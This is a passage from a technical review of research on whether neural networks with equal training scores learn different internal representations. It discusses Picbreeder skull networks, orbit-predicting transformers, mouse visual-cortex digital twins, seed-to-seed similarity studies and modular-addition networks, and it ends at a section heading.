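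The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked favourites, and the software randomly changed the networks that generated them, sometimes adding units or connections. Other visitors could continue from any published image. This process is called open-ended search because it has no fixed target. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull.

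To make the second network, the researchers first rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation. They then gave this architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull at 256 by 256 pixels. After 100,000 updates, its image looked identical to the evolved network's. Because both networks have the same layers and types of unit, architecture can't explain the differences between them.

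In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output represents the two halves of the skull as mirror images, and many units show fine, irregular patterns that don't resemble a skull.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the image at each value. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made an eye appear to wink. Most changes preserved the symmetry. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and almost always broke the symmetry.

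A simpler image shows why this can happen. Suppose a picture contains two identical spots, equally far to the left and right of the centre. Let $b(u)$ be the brightness of a spot on the right at horizontal position $u$, with $b(u) = 0$ when $u \le 0$. Two networks could compute the picture as

$$f(x) = w\,b(|x|), \qquad g(x) = w_L\,b(-x) + w_R\,b(x).$$

When every weight equals 1, $f$ and $g$ draw the same picture. Doubling $w$ in $f$ brightens both spots, but doubling $w_L$ in $g$ brightens only the left one, because $g$ stores the same spot twice.

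Kumar and colleagues call a representation like $g$ fractured, meaning that it splits one concept into separate, redundant pieces. A representation is entangled if things that should vary independently change together. In a network trained to draw an apple, for example, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The evolved version had a weight that swung the stem around the top of the apple. The researchers hypothesize that conventional training towards a single fixed objective tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

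Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network looks disorderly only because they had examined individual units, which a rotation would mix. When they redrew its activity along its directions of largest variation, it looked only slightly more orderly. They also varied groups of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to rotating the layer at random and then varying one weight. If the trained network were a rotated copy of the evolved one, these changes should affect both similarly. But the evolved skull still changed in an orderly way, and the trained skull still broke up. Networks made only of ReLU units were disorderly too. The researchers judged order by eye, however, and did not score it numerically.

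A more serious objection is that these are tiny networks, each fitted to one image. The training error on a single skull doesn't depend on whether the network stores its two halves together or separately. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might unify the halves, and leave that experiment for later. The comparison also changes several things at once, since the evolved network grew gradually, under human selection, without a target. The paper cites a 2011 experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as explicit targets, produced larger networks than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm.

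To extend their argument to language models, Kumar and colleagues compare the skull to a model's answers to all possible questions. By this analogy, a model could in principle answer everything correctly and still have a fractured representation. They also give the example of GPT-3, a model from 2020, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 added both correctly. The researchers point out that GPT-4 could have a single procedure for addition or just many separate ones that cover more cases.

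The GPT-3 example is weaker evidence than the skull networks because the model's answers were wrong. Failing one of two similar questions suggests that the model uses separate procedures for them, but doesn't show those procedures directly. Kumar and colleagues also cite research on the internals of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. That model tracked the board with many narrow rules, including one for a few particular squares, which is closer to what they mean by fracture. The skull networks show that ordinary training can produce a disorderly representation behind a correct output, but they don't show how often this happens in large models.

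Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to make later learning harder. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) pursues this idea, partly through experiments on Picbreeder networks. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a term to the training objective to encourage regular patterns of activity like those in Picbreeder networks.

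### A transformer that predicts planetary orbits

Judging the skull networks was easy because anyone can see that a skull is roughly symmetric. The laws of motion provide a more precise standard for a network that predicts orbits. Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

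$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Accurate predictions don't show which description, if either, a network uses.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer had 109 million weights and received the planets' past positions as a sequence of symbols, as a language model receives text. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

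The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer, training it further on a small amount of data to predict forces. They reasoned that a network that already represents the quantities in Newton's law should need only a few examples to learn this task. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the observations, and it predicted the rest poorly. For comparison, they gave a simple method the same number of labels, along with the true masses, relative positions and velocities. This method, which copies from the most similar labelled examples, predicted the forces well.

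In a larger test, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then described the predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of 1,000 points each, calling each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant | Missing quantities |
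|---|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ | $m_1$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | $m_2$, $r$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | $m_2$, $r$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ | $m_2$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | $m_1$, $r$ |

None of the formulas resembles Newton's law, and three leave out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers applied it to the comparison method's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample.

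The five formulas are weaker evidence of five separate laws than they appear. All the predictions came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. If no short formula fits that function well, the search may return a different poor fit for each sample. The comparison shows that the search works on accurate predictions, but not that it is stable on inaccurate ones. The result is therefore better evidence that the transformer did not learn Newton's law than that it switches between laws.

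The simulations also made the masses hard to infer. Planets are so much lighter than their sun that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path. To help with this, Vafa and colleagues included two labelled observations from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predictions gave the incorrect formula $F \propto m_1e^{-r}$. The original transformer still did badly in the test on our own solar system, which largely avoids the problem of inferring masses. For that test, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses and leaves only the dependence on position.

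The main reply concerns how the transformer received the positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol. Each symbol starts with a random list of numbers, so neighbouring positions are initially no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn which are close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the published network's lists with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. They argue that a network without an accurate map of space can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces. They acknowledge that the network could in principle store the map in a form that a linear probe can't read.

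Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, adding random noise to the past positions to make long predictions more stable. The networks no longer had to learn a map, but they still did not represent force precisely when they could use a long history. They did so only when limited to the two most recent positions, which are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's laws over short steps. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ of linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

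| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse | Long-range prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

The network given a long history represented Kepler's ellipses more precisely than Newton's forces, and it also gave better predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects a calculation from two points more than an ellipse fitted to many. Someone choosing between these networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one that represents force less precisely.

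These experiments were simpler than the original because the sun's pull was the same in every simulated system, so the network never had to infer a mass. Liu and colleagues also used probes instead of fine-tuning, so they did not test whether the networks could readily use the information about force for a new task. Neither probing nor fine-tuning can identify the method a network uses unless researchers already have a candidate method to test for. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own test.

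They also trained five types of network to predict the next move in Othello. The networks scored almost equally, with between 99.2% and 99.9% of their top choices being legal. They then fine-tuned each to predict which player had more pieces on the board. Accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 97.0%, although some of the spread may reflect how easily each architecture learns. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the results often contained mistakes but still implied the correct set of legal moves. The networks seemed to represent mainly what they needed to predict the next move.

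### Digital twins of the mouse visual cortex

In neuroscience, a digital twin is a network trained to predict how recorded neurons respond to what an animal sees. Researchers can run experiments on the twin that would be difficult in a living brain, but their conclusions may depend on both how well the twin predicts the neurons and how it represents images.

In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), Lima, Beyeler and colleagues trained twins on recordings from the primary visual cortex of three freely moving mice. Each twin received five frames of video and predicted the neurons' activity at the next moment. An encoder turned each frame into 108 numbers, a recurrent layer combined the frames, and a separate head for each mouse produced the predictions. The researchers compared eight encoder architectures, with three seeds each, and kept the data, objective and rest of the network the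 same.

They then froze the twins and trained linear probes for three visual tasks not used in the original training: identifying the orientation of a striped pattern, detecting a faint target, and judging the direction of moving dots. In the table, prediction is the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Guessing would score 0.125 on orientation and 0.5 on the other two tasks.

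| Encoder | Prediction | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| Original CNN | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| ResNet | 0.484 | 0.615 | 0.868 | 0.515 |
| MobileNet | 0.473 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.505 |
| EfficientNet | 0.466 | 0.548 | 0.880 | 0.514 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |
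| ShuffleNet | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.704 | 0.510 |

SqueezeNet and the original CNN, a convolutional network from earlier research on the same recordings, predict the neurons' activity about equally well. They have nearly the same scores for contrast and motion, but differ by 16 percentage points on orientation. RegNet and AlexNet differ by only 0.003 in prediction but by almost 20 percentage points on orientation.

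The orientation probe used the output of each twin's encoder, and the other two probes used the recurrent layer. SqueezeNet and the original CNN may therefore differ more in the encoder than in later processing. The orientation scores also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 9 points for SqueezeNet, so three seeds give only a rough estimate of the gap. Part of the gap could come from the probes. Lima and colleagues standardized the activity before fitting the motion probes, because the fits were otherwise unreliable, but did not do so for orientation.

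The researchers also showed the encoders striped patterns and recorded which patterns each of the 108 output units responded to. Most architectures had units with moderate orientation selectivity and a preference for broad stripes, broadly as in the mouse cortex. But the distributions of these properties differed between architectures, as did the distribution of the contrast at which a unit reached half its maximum response. This half-maximum contrast correlated strongly with the contrast probe's accuracy ($r = 0.83$).

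To describe the geometry of the recurrent layer, they measured how its variance was spread over different directions of activity. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$th largest direction, they fitted

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}.$$

The larger $\alpha$ is, the more a few directions dominate the activity, rather than it being spread evenly. Earlier recordings from mouse visual cortex gave an $\alpha$ close to 1. The twins' values were higher, but the better predictors generally had values closer to the mouse's, with a correlation of $-0.81$ between $\alpha$ and prediction.

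Prediction scores were therefore informative about the representations. They also correlated with probe accuracy across the eight architectures, at 0.88 for contrast, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion, though the motion correlation could plausibly be due to chance. Because the sample was only eight related architectures, these figures may not hold for other kinds of twin. Even within this group, a correlation of 0.79 leaves about 38% of the variation in orientation accuracy unexplained.

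The correlations for individual neurons vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Lima and colleagues note that two twins with similar average correlations could predict different neurons well. Some of the internal differences may therefore accompany differences in output.

In all three studies, the internal differences showed up only in tests other than the training score. Kumar and colleagues changed the weights, Vafa and colleagues gave the network a new task, and Lima and colleagues fitted probes for visual properties that the networks had not been trained to output. Because the comparisons varied the search method, the available history or the architecture, they don't show how much a representation changes when only the random seed is different.

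## Experiments that retrain the same network

Researchers measure how much a representation depends on chance by training one architecture several times on the same data and comparing the results. The early studies used image classifiers and reached different conclusions depending on how they defined equivalence between representations. Later studies also varied the order of training tasks, or retrained language models and small networks that do arithmetic.

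### Matching individual units

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random starting weights. All four had an architecture close to that of AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, and classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The researchers recorded every unit's activity on these images and calculated its correlation with every unit in the same layer of another network. This test uses the strictest definition of equivalence, under which two networks may differ only in the order of their units.

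Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. When several units could share a partner, the correlations in the first layer ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had a near-perfect counterpart and others had no close one. When each unit had to have a different partner, most pairings stayed the same, but the poor matches became much worse. They suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. For example, if one network has six units for faces and the other has five, the sixth would be paired with an almost unrelated unit.

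They therefore also tried to predict each unit from a few units of the other network. They concluded that the networks learn many of the same small groups of directions but divide each group among their units differently. The average match was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) similarly compared five copies of the language model GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. Only 1% to 5% of the units responded consistently to the same inputs across the copies. The copies could still agree much more closely under a looser standard, such as one that treats representations as the same if they differ only by a rotation.

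### Random labels and wider networks

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, used a much looser standard, which ignores any invertible linear map. Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, finds a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in another that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next-best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. This gives a list of correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$, which the researchers combined into a distance,

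$$d = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ reflects how much of the layer's activity the $i$th sum accounts for. Morcos and colleagues introduced the weights because many of the sums kept changing long after a network's performance had settled, which suggests that the performance didn't depend on those sums.

One experiment compared five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with five trained on the same photographs with shuffled labels. The shuffled labels were the same for all five networks, which could only memorize them. Both groups reached almost zero training error. In the early layers, the networks were equally similar within each group, but in the later layers those trained on true labels were more similar to one another than those trained on shuffled labels. The memorizing networks were no more similar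 to one another than to the networks trained on true labels.

On the training images, the networks within each group gave nearly identical outputs. On new images, only those trained with true labels still agreed. Groups of networks with perfect training scores can therefore differ greatly in consistency. Even among the networks trained with true labels, the later layers fell well short of matching.

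Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of networks with different numbers of filters per layer, and found that wider networks were more consistent. Across these networks, the correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96. They suggested that the distance, which requires only training images, could predict test accuracy. But greater width may have raised accuracy and consistency separately, so the correlation doesn't show that the more accurate of two equally wide designs is also more consistent.

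In a third experiment, 200 networks with the same architecture but various learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each weight update) fell into five clusters with different representations. The clusters almost exactly matched groups that earlier research had found by removing units and measuring how well each network still performed.

### Changing only the starting weights

Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of each of three architectures, two on CIFAR-10 and the third, AlexNet, on ImageNet. They gave every copy of an architecture the same training images in the same order, so the copies differed only in their starting weights. They scored the consistency of two networks as the squared correlation between the networks' distance matrices.

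| Architecture | Accuracy | Lowest consistency in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C | 84.4% to 85.9% | 44% |
| All-CNN-7 | 77.6% to 79.0% | 71% |
| AlexNet | 58.1% on average | 62% |

Copies were very similar in the first layer and diverged with depth, although AlexNet's consistency recovered to 84% in the layer before the output. The researchers also trained networks on separate photographs of the same categories. Changing only the starting weights reduced consistency about as much as changing all the training images.

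The 44% figure depends partly on the distance measure. It comes from correlation distance, which neuroscientists commonly use and which ignores the overall strength of a response. With Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the same layer scored 74%. Consistency still fell with depth under every distance measure the researchers tried.

The copies largely agreed on which categories lie close together and disagreed mostly about how to arrange the images within a category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activity for each category and compared only these ten averages, consistency in the last layer of All-CNN-C rose from 44% to 88%. Averaging alone doesn't explain the rise, since averages over random groups of images were significantly less consistent. Training rewards a classifier for separating dogs from other things, but leaves it mostly free to arrange the individual photographs of dogs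 in different ways.

Dropout, which switches off each unit at random with a fixed probability during training so the network can't depend too heavily on any one, reduced the differences. With a probability of 0.6, consistency in the last layer rose from 44% to 64.7%. Keeping dropout on during the test as well, and averaging ten distance matrices for each network, raised it to 67.8%. Dropout packed the images of a category more tightly around their average, and the averages were already consistent between copies. At a probability of 0.8, the consistency of the averages fell from 88% to 74%, and overall consistency also fell.

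Mehrer and colleagues also measured the copies' consistency during training. It was highest after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. Consistency and accuracy increased together in the wide-network experiment, but that experiment compared finished networks of different widths rather than stages in the training of a single design. Accuracy therefore has no fixed relationship with consistency across the two experiments.

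Some of the early agreement may come from the architecture. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared untrained copies of vision networks and found that the overlap between their local neighbourhoods averaged 0.83, against about 0.54 for untrained networks from different families. Training changed these neighbourhoods a great deal. A high similarity score between two seeds is therefore hard to interpret without the score for the same two networks before training.

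Mehrer and colleagues advise neuroscientists to treat networks like experimental participants and base their conclusions on a group, because a single network might match brain recordings well or badly by chance. Measuring consistency first gives a rough idea of how many networks a study needs.

### Differences in representation and differences in prediction

Retrained networks can differ in their predictions as well as their internal activity. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues measured the two separately in *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning* (2022). They define representational multiplicity as the variation in internal activity among networks with similar accuracy. They measure predictive multiplicity by taking the standard deviation of the networks' predictions for each input and averaging it over all inputs.

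On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a nine-category version of CIFAR-10, lower learning rates and larger batches reduced both kinds of variation. Both settings predictably affected how much the representations varied between runs, though neither is obviously a choice about representations.

Like Klabunde and colleagues, Heljakka and colleagues note that different representations can produce the same predictions on a given test. But they claim that whenever representations differ, the predictions will differ on some other input. Sevetlidis's networks are a counterexample, because their heads ignore the appended information. The claim may still be a reasonable guide to separately trained networks, whose heads are unlikely to ignore all the differences between the networks' representations. Heljakka and colleagues recommend exposing these differences instead of trying to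 remove them, since each representation may capture something about the data that the others miss.

### Learning the same tasks in opposite orders

The networks in the studies described so far differed from the start of training, but Mutlu's paired digit networks started from the same weights. The two networks in each pair differed only in which digits they learned first, 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. Each network trained for ten passes through the data on each set of digits, and then both trained on all ten digits.

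Without the shared phase, catastrophic forgetting would have left each network good only at the digits it had learned last. Mutlu checked each pair at intervals during this phase. He counted a pair as matched at the first check where both networks had at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Of the 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 updates.

He measured the remaining internal difference as one minus the average linear CKA of two layers, so a score of 0 means perfect agreement. The table includes two more experiments with five pairs each.

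| Stage of comparison | Pairs | Difference score | Prediction disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| When accuracies first matched | 16 | 0.139 | 3.06% |
| After 10,000 shared updates | 20 | 0.153 | 2.74% |
| After 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.190 | 2.93% |
| Upright and rotated digits, when accuracies first matched | 5 | 0.162 | 3.17% |

In the matched pairs, the score ranged from 0.103 to 0.212, so every pair kept a measurable difference. The longer experiment ran for 50,000 updates to test whether the difference would eventually fade. This is about 128 passes through the shared images, compared with ten for each earlier task. The score for these five pairs rose from 0.153 at 10,000 updates to 0.190 at 50,000. With so few pairs, the rise could be due to chance ($p = 0.060$), and Mutlu claims only that the score did not move toward zero.

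In the original experiment, learning the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9 trained separate output units, which might leave an unusual kind of trace. The rotated-digit experiment addressed this objection by using all ten digits in both tasks, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. The difference persisted, so it doesn't depend on splitting the labels.

The accuracy gap between linear probes on the paired networks was larger with fewer labelled images. With 25 images per digit, probes on the networks that started with digits 0 to 4 were about 1 percentage point more accurate than probes on their partners. The gap shrank to 0.29 points with 100 images, and with 500 an equivalence test placed it within the half-point margin Mutlu had set in advance.

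Mutlu also tested a possible mechanism. A ReLU unit passes no training signal when its input is negative, so units shaped by the early task might get stuck. LeakyReLU lets through 1% of a negative input, so some training signal still passes. After 50,000 updates, the LeakyReLU networks scored 0.115, compared with 0.155 for ReLU networks trained at the same learning rate. The score was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs, but the result is inconclusive. A paired $t$-test gave $p = 0.097$, and a rank-based test gave 0.0625, the lowest value that test can produce with five pairs. LeakyReLU networks also disagreed on fewer answers, 1.44% compared with 2.56% for ReLU networks.

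The study is a single-author preprint about one small network and one easy dataset. Mutlu trained without weight decay. In the theory of Braun and colleagues, this penalty pushes two-layer linear networks towards a unique similarity matrix, so the difference might fade if training included it. More importantly, he reports no pairs of runs with the same task order and different seeds, so it is unclear how much of the 0.139 comes from the task order and how much would appear between any two runs.

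*Lost but not erased* (2026) looks for traces of a forgotten language in speech models. The researchers train models on one language and then another, and compare their similarity matrices for 500 recordings in the first language with those of models never trained on it. To estimate how much similarity to expect after full adaptation, they also compare two models trained only on the second language, from different starting weights.

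Shared early training can also make networks more alike. In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), language models learned an artificial grammar, either all of it from the start or one part first. Across 30 seeds, the models that started with one part had representations more similar to one another, as measured by CKA, and this remained true after they trained on the full grammar. Together with Mutlu's results, this suggests that early training has a lasting influence on which of the many possible representations a network learns.

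### Language models trained from many seeds

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, a family of openly published language models, to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs used the same text but differed in their starting weights and in how they divided the text into batches.

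Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds. Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size, and only these two had sudden spikes in their training loss. Individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as on a test with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

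The researchers also report that the representations stayed similar across seeds, but their evidence is indirect. They trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and found that the probes' scores developed similarly in every run. They also measured the angles between probes, but only for successive checkpoints of the same run. These results show that similar information became available at a similar stage of each run, but not that it was arranged in the same way, because a probe can compensate for a rotation or stretch of the representations.

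Other claims of agreement between language-model seeds also rely on measures that don't capture the full representation. *Logic Before Language* (2026) calculated CKA between every pair of layers within a model and found that the pattern of scores was nearly identical across three seeds (correlation above 0.99). Two models can share this pattern and still represent the same sentence differently. For example, if every layer changes its input only slightly, all the scores will be high whatever the layers contain. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that four seeds produced two-dimensional maps of tokens with the same large-scale shape. The maps summarize how sensitive the model's components are to each token and leave out most of the fine detail in which seeds could differ.

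Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, directly compared networks trained from different seeds by correlating their distance matrices. They trained ten copies each of three kinds of two-layer language model on Brocanto2, an artificial language. One kind learned to predict the next word, another learned to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and the third learned the same judgment from rewards. The researchers also had 102 adults learn the language with feedback and scanned their brains on the first day. They then mapped where in the brain activity patterns resembled each copy's representation.

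| Training objective | Correlation between seeds, layers 1 and 2 | Correlation between brain maps, layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.87, 0.86 |
| Grammaticality judgment | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.11, 0.13 |

The models that judged grammaticality had slightly more consistent representations than the predictive models, but their brain maps hardly agreed at all. Yang and colleagues call the representations of both kinds of model reproducible, but squaring the correlations gives roughly 50% to 60% shared variance, within the range that Mehrer and colleagues described as substantial individual differences. A correlation of 0.76 between two networks leaves about 42% of the variance unshared, and the part that resembles the brain may lie mostly in that 42%. A researcher who trained only one grammaticality model could have published a brain map that a model trained from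 another seed would not reproduce, a danger Mehrer and colleagues had warned about.

The reward-trained models were also accurate but did not significantly resemble the brain activity, even when their distance matrices were averaged. Their accuracy averaged 96%, and the correlations between seeds were about 0.7.

### Equal training scores and unequal later learning

Kumar and colleagues expected poorly organized representations to make later learning harder. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested whether differences between seeds affect later learning in this way. They trained 278 copies of a six-layer transformer on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the network could learn the map only from the statements. The final training losses of all the copies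 were within 5% of one another.

The researchers then fine-tuned every copy on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each connect two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The test questions mixed the two regions, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across seeds.

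On new questions of the familiar kind, the median copy scored 89%, and copies that failed on mixed questions did as well as those that succeeded. Training loss was only weakly related to performance on mixed questions. Of the 15 copies that scored at least 30% on them, two were among the 27 with the lowest loss, about as many as would be expected by chance. Changing the data order during fine-tuning usually affected the result much less than changing the original seed.

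To test whether the representation was responsible, Yang and Park trained two unsuccessful networks to match a successful network's representation. They continued training these networks on the original statements, with a penalty on the squared distance between their fifth-layer activity and the successful network's, and kept the penalty during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained the same networks to match the successful network's output probabilities, accuracy stayed at 7%.

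Before any copying, the successful and unsuccessful networks already agreed on 81% of next-symbol predictions, and copying outputs raised this only to 83% or 84%. A much more exact copy might therefore also transfer the ability. Copying the representation was only partly successful too, since the source network scored at least 40%. But when Yang and Park used 274 different networks as sources for one recipient, the recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with a measure of how well each source generalized.

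A separate experiment added each city's true coordinates to the network's internal activity throughout training, which raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%. Adding coordinates shuffled among the cities left accuracy at 17%, so the gain came from the correct geometry and not just from giving each city a consistent label.

The task is artificial and rewards the kind of map that varied between seeds, so the sevenfold range may be unusually large. But Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on two sizes of Pythia. At 160 million weights, a network that copied a strong seed's representation scored 0.403 on unfamiliar questions that combine two facts, compared with 0.256 for a network that copied its own earlier representation. At 410 million weights, copying helped in 22 of 24 tests on deep layers. Copying early layers had no effect at either size.

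### Networks that do modular addition

For most networks, researchers can compare representations but can't say exactly what computation they serve. Small networks trained on arithmetic are an exception. In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 equals 2 on a 12-hour clock. Networks often solve this task by placing the numbers on circles. For a limit $n$ and a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the point

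$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{n}.$$

The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score that includes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Adding these terms for several frequencies $w$ widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the others.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied this method in a more general setting, where the network combines two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations or two ways of reordering five objects. For addition modulo 113, networks trained from four random seeds all reached a test loss below 0.0000004, but each used a different set of frequencies.

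| Seed | Frequencies | Share of output variation the method explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 96.9% |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 | 95.2% |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 97.9% |

The frequency determines which numbers the network represents as similar. On a circle with frequency 16, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and 106, because $16 \times 7 = 112$, one step short of a full turn of 113 steps. With frequency 12, they are 47 and 66. Both arrangements work equally well for addition.

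The effect on similarity scores is easy to calculate in an idealized case. Suppose that each network's representation of the input numbers contains only its listed frequencies, all equally strong. The similarity matrices for two different frequencies are then completely uncorrelated, and for sets of frequencies $K$ and $K'$,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{|K\cap K'|}{\sqrt{|K|\,|K'|}}.$$

Only seeds 1 and 3 share a frequency, so their CKA would be $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29, and the other five pairs would score exactly 0. On this standard measure, most pairs would have nothing in common, even though all the networks answer almost perfectly and use the same method. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports the same kind of variation across ten seeds of a network that learned addition, with the dataset, architecture and training settings fixed.

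The shared method explains less in more complicated groups. For the rotations and reflections of a regular 59-sided polygon, it accounted for 46% to 68%, across three seeds, of the variation in the networks' outputs. Much of what those networks compute could therefore differ between runs in ways the frequencies don't describe.

Even for modular addition, researchers disagree about whether networks use one method or several. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described two, both of which represent the numbers being added as points on a circle. A "clock" network multiplies the coordinates of the two points, which adds their angles. A "pizza" network averages the two points, giving a point inside the circle, and works out the answer from that point's direction. Multiplication is difficult for a ReLU network, whereas the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

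The two methods produce different scores. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains, the pizza method gives

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

while the clock method lacks the first factor. This factor is small when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite, so their average is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A pizza network needs other frequencies to cover these cases. Clock and pizza networks can thus give the same answers with different degrees of confidence.

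*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later examined published examples of both kinds of network and argued that they carry out the same abstract procedure. A unit with a given frequency responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. With a limit of 59 and a frequency of 15, a unit that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 is about 4. Each frequency narrows the answer to such a set, and several frequencies together leave one candidate. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. When the numbers were relabelled to undo the effect of frequency, the units of a pizza network looked the same as simple periodic units.

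*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar position through geometry. If each of two numbers is a point on its own circle, the pair is a point on a torus, the surface of a ring, and addition maps the pair to a point on a single circle. The paper hypothesizes that clock and pizza networks both approximate this map, but through different intermediate steps.

On this account, the two kinds of network share an algorithm, but a comparison of representations measures the intermediate steps. The standard similarity scores also compare the two networks' responses to the same input, so they don't count networks as equivalent if they match only after the numbers are relabelled. Whether the seed changes the solution therefore depends on whether one compares the algorithm or the activity at a particular layer.

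## Experiments with noise

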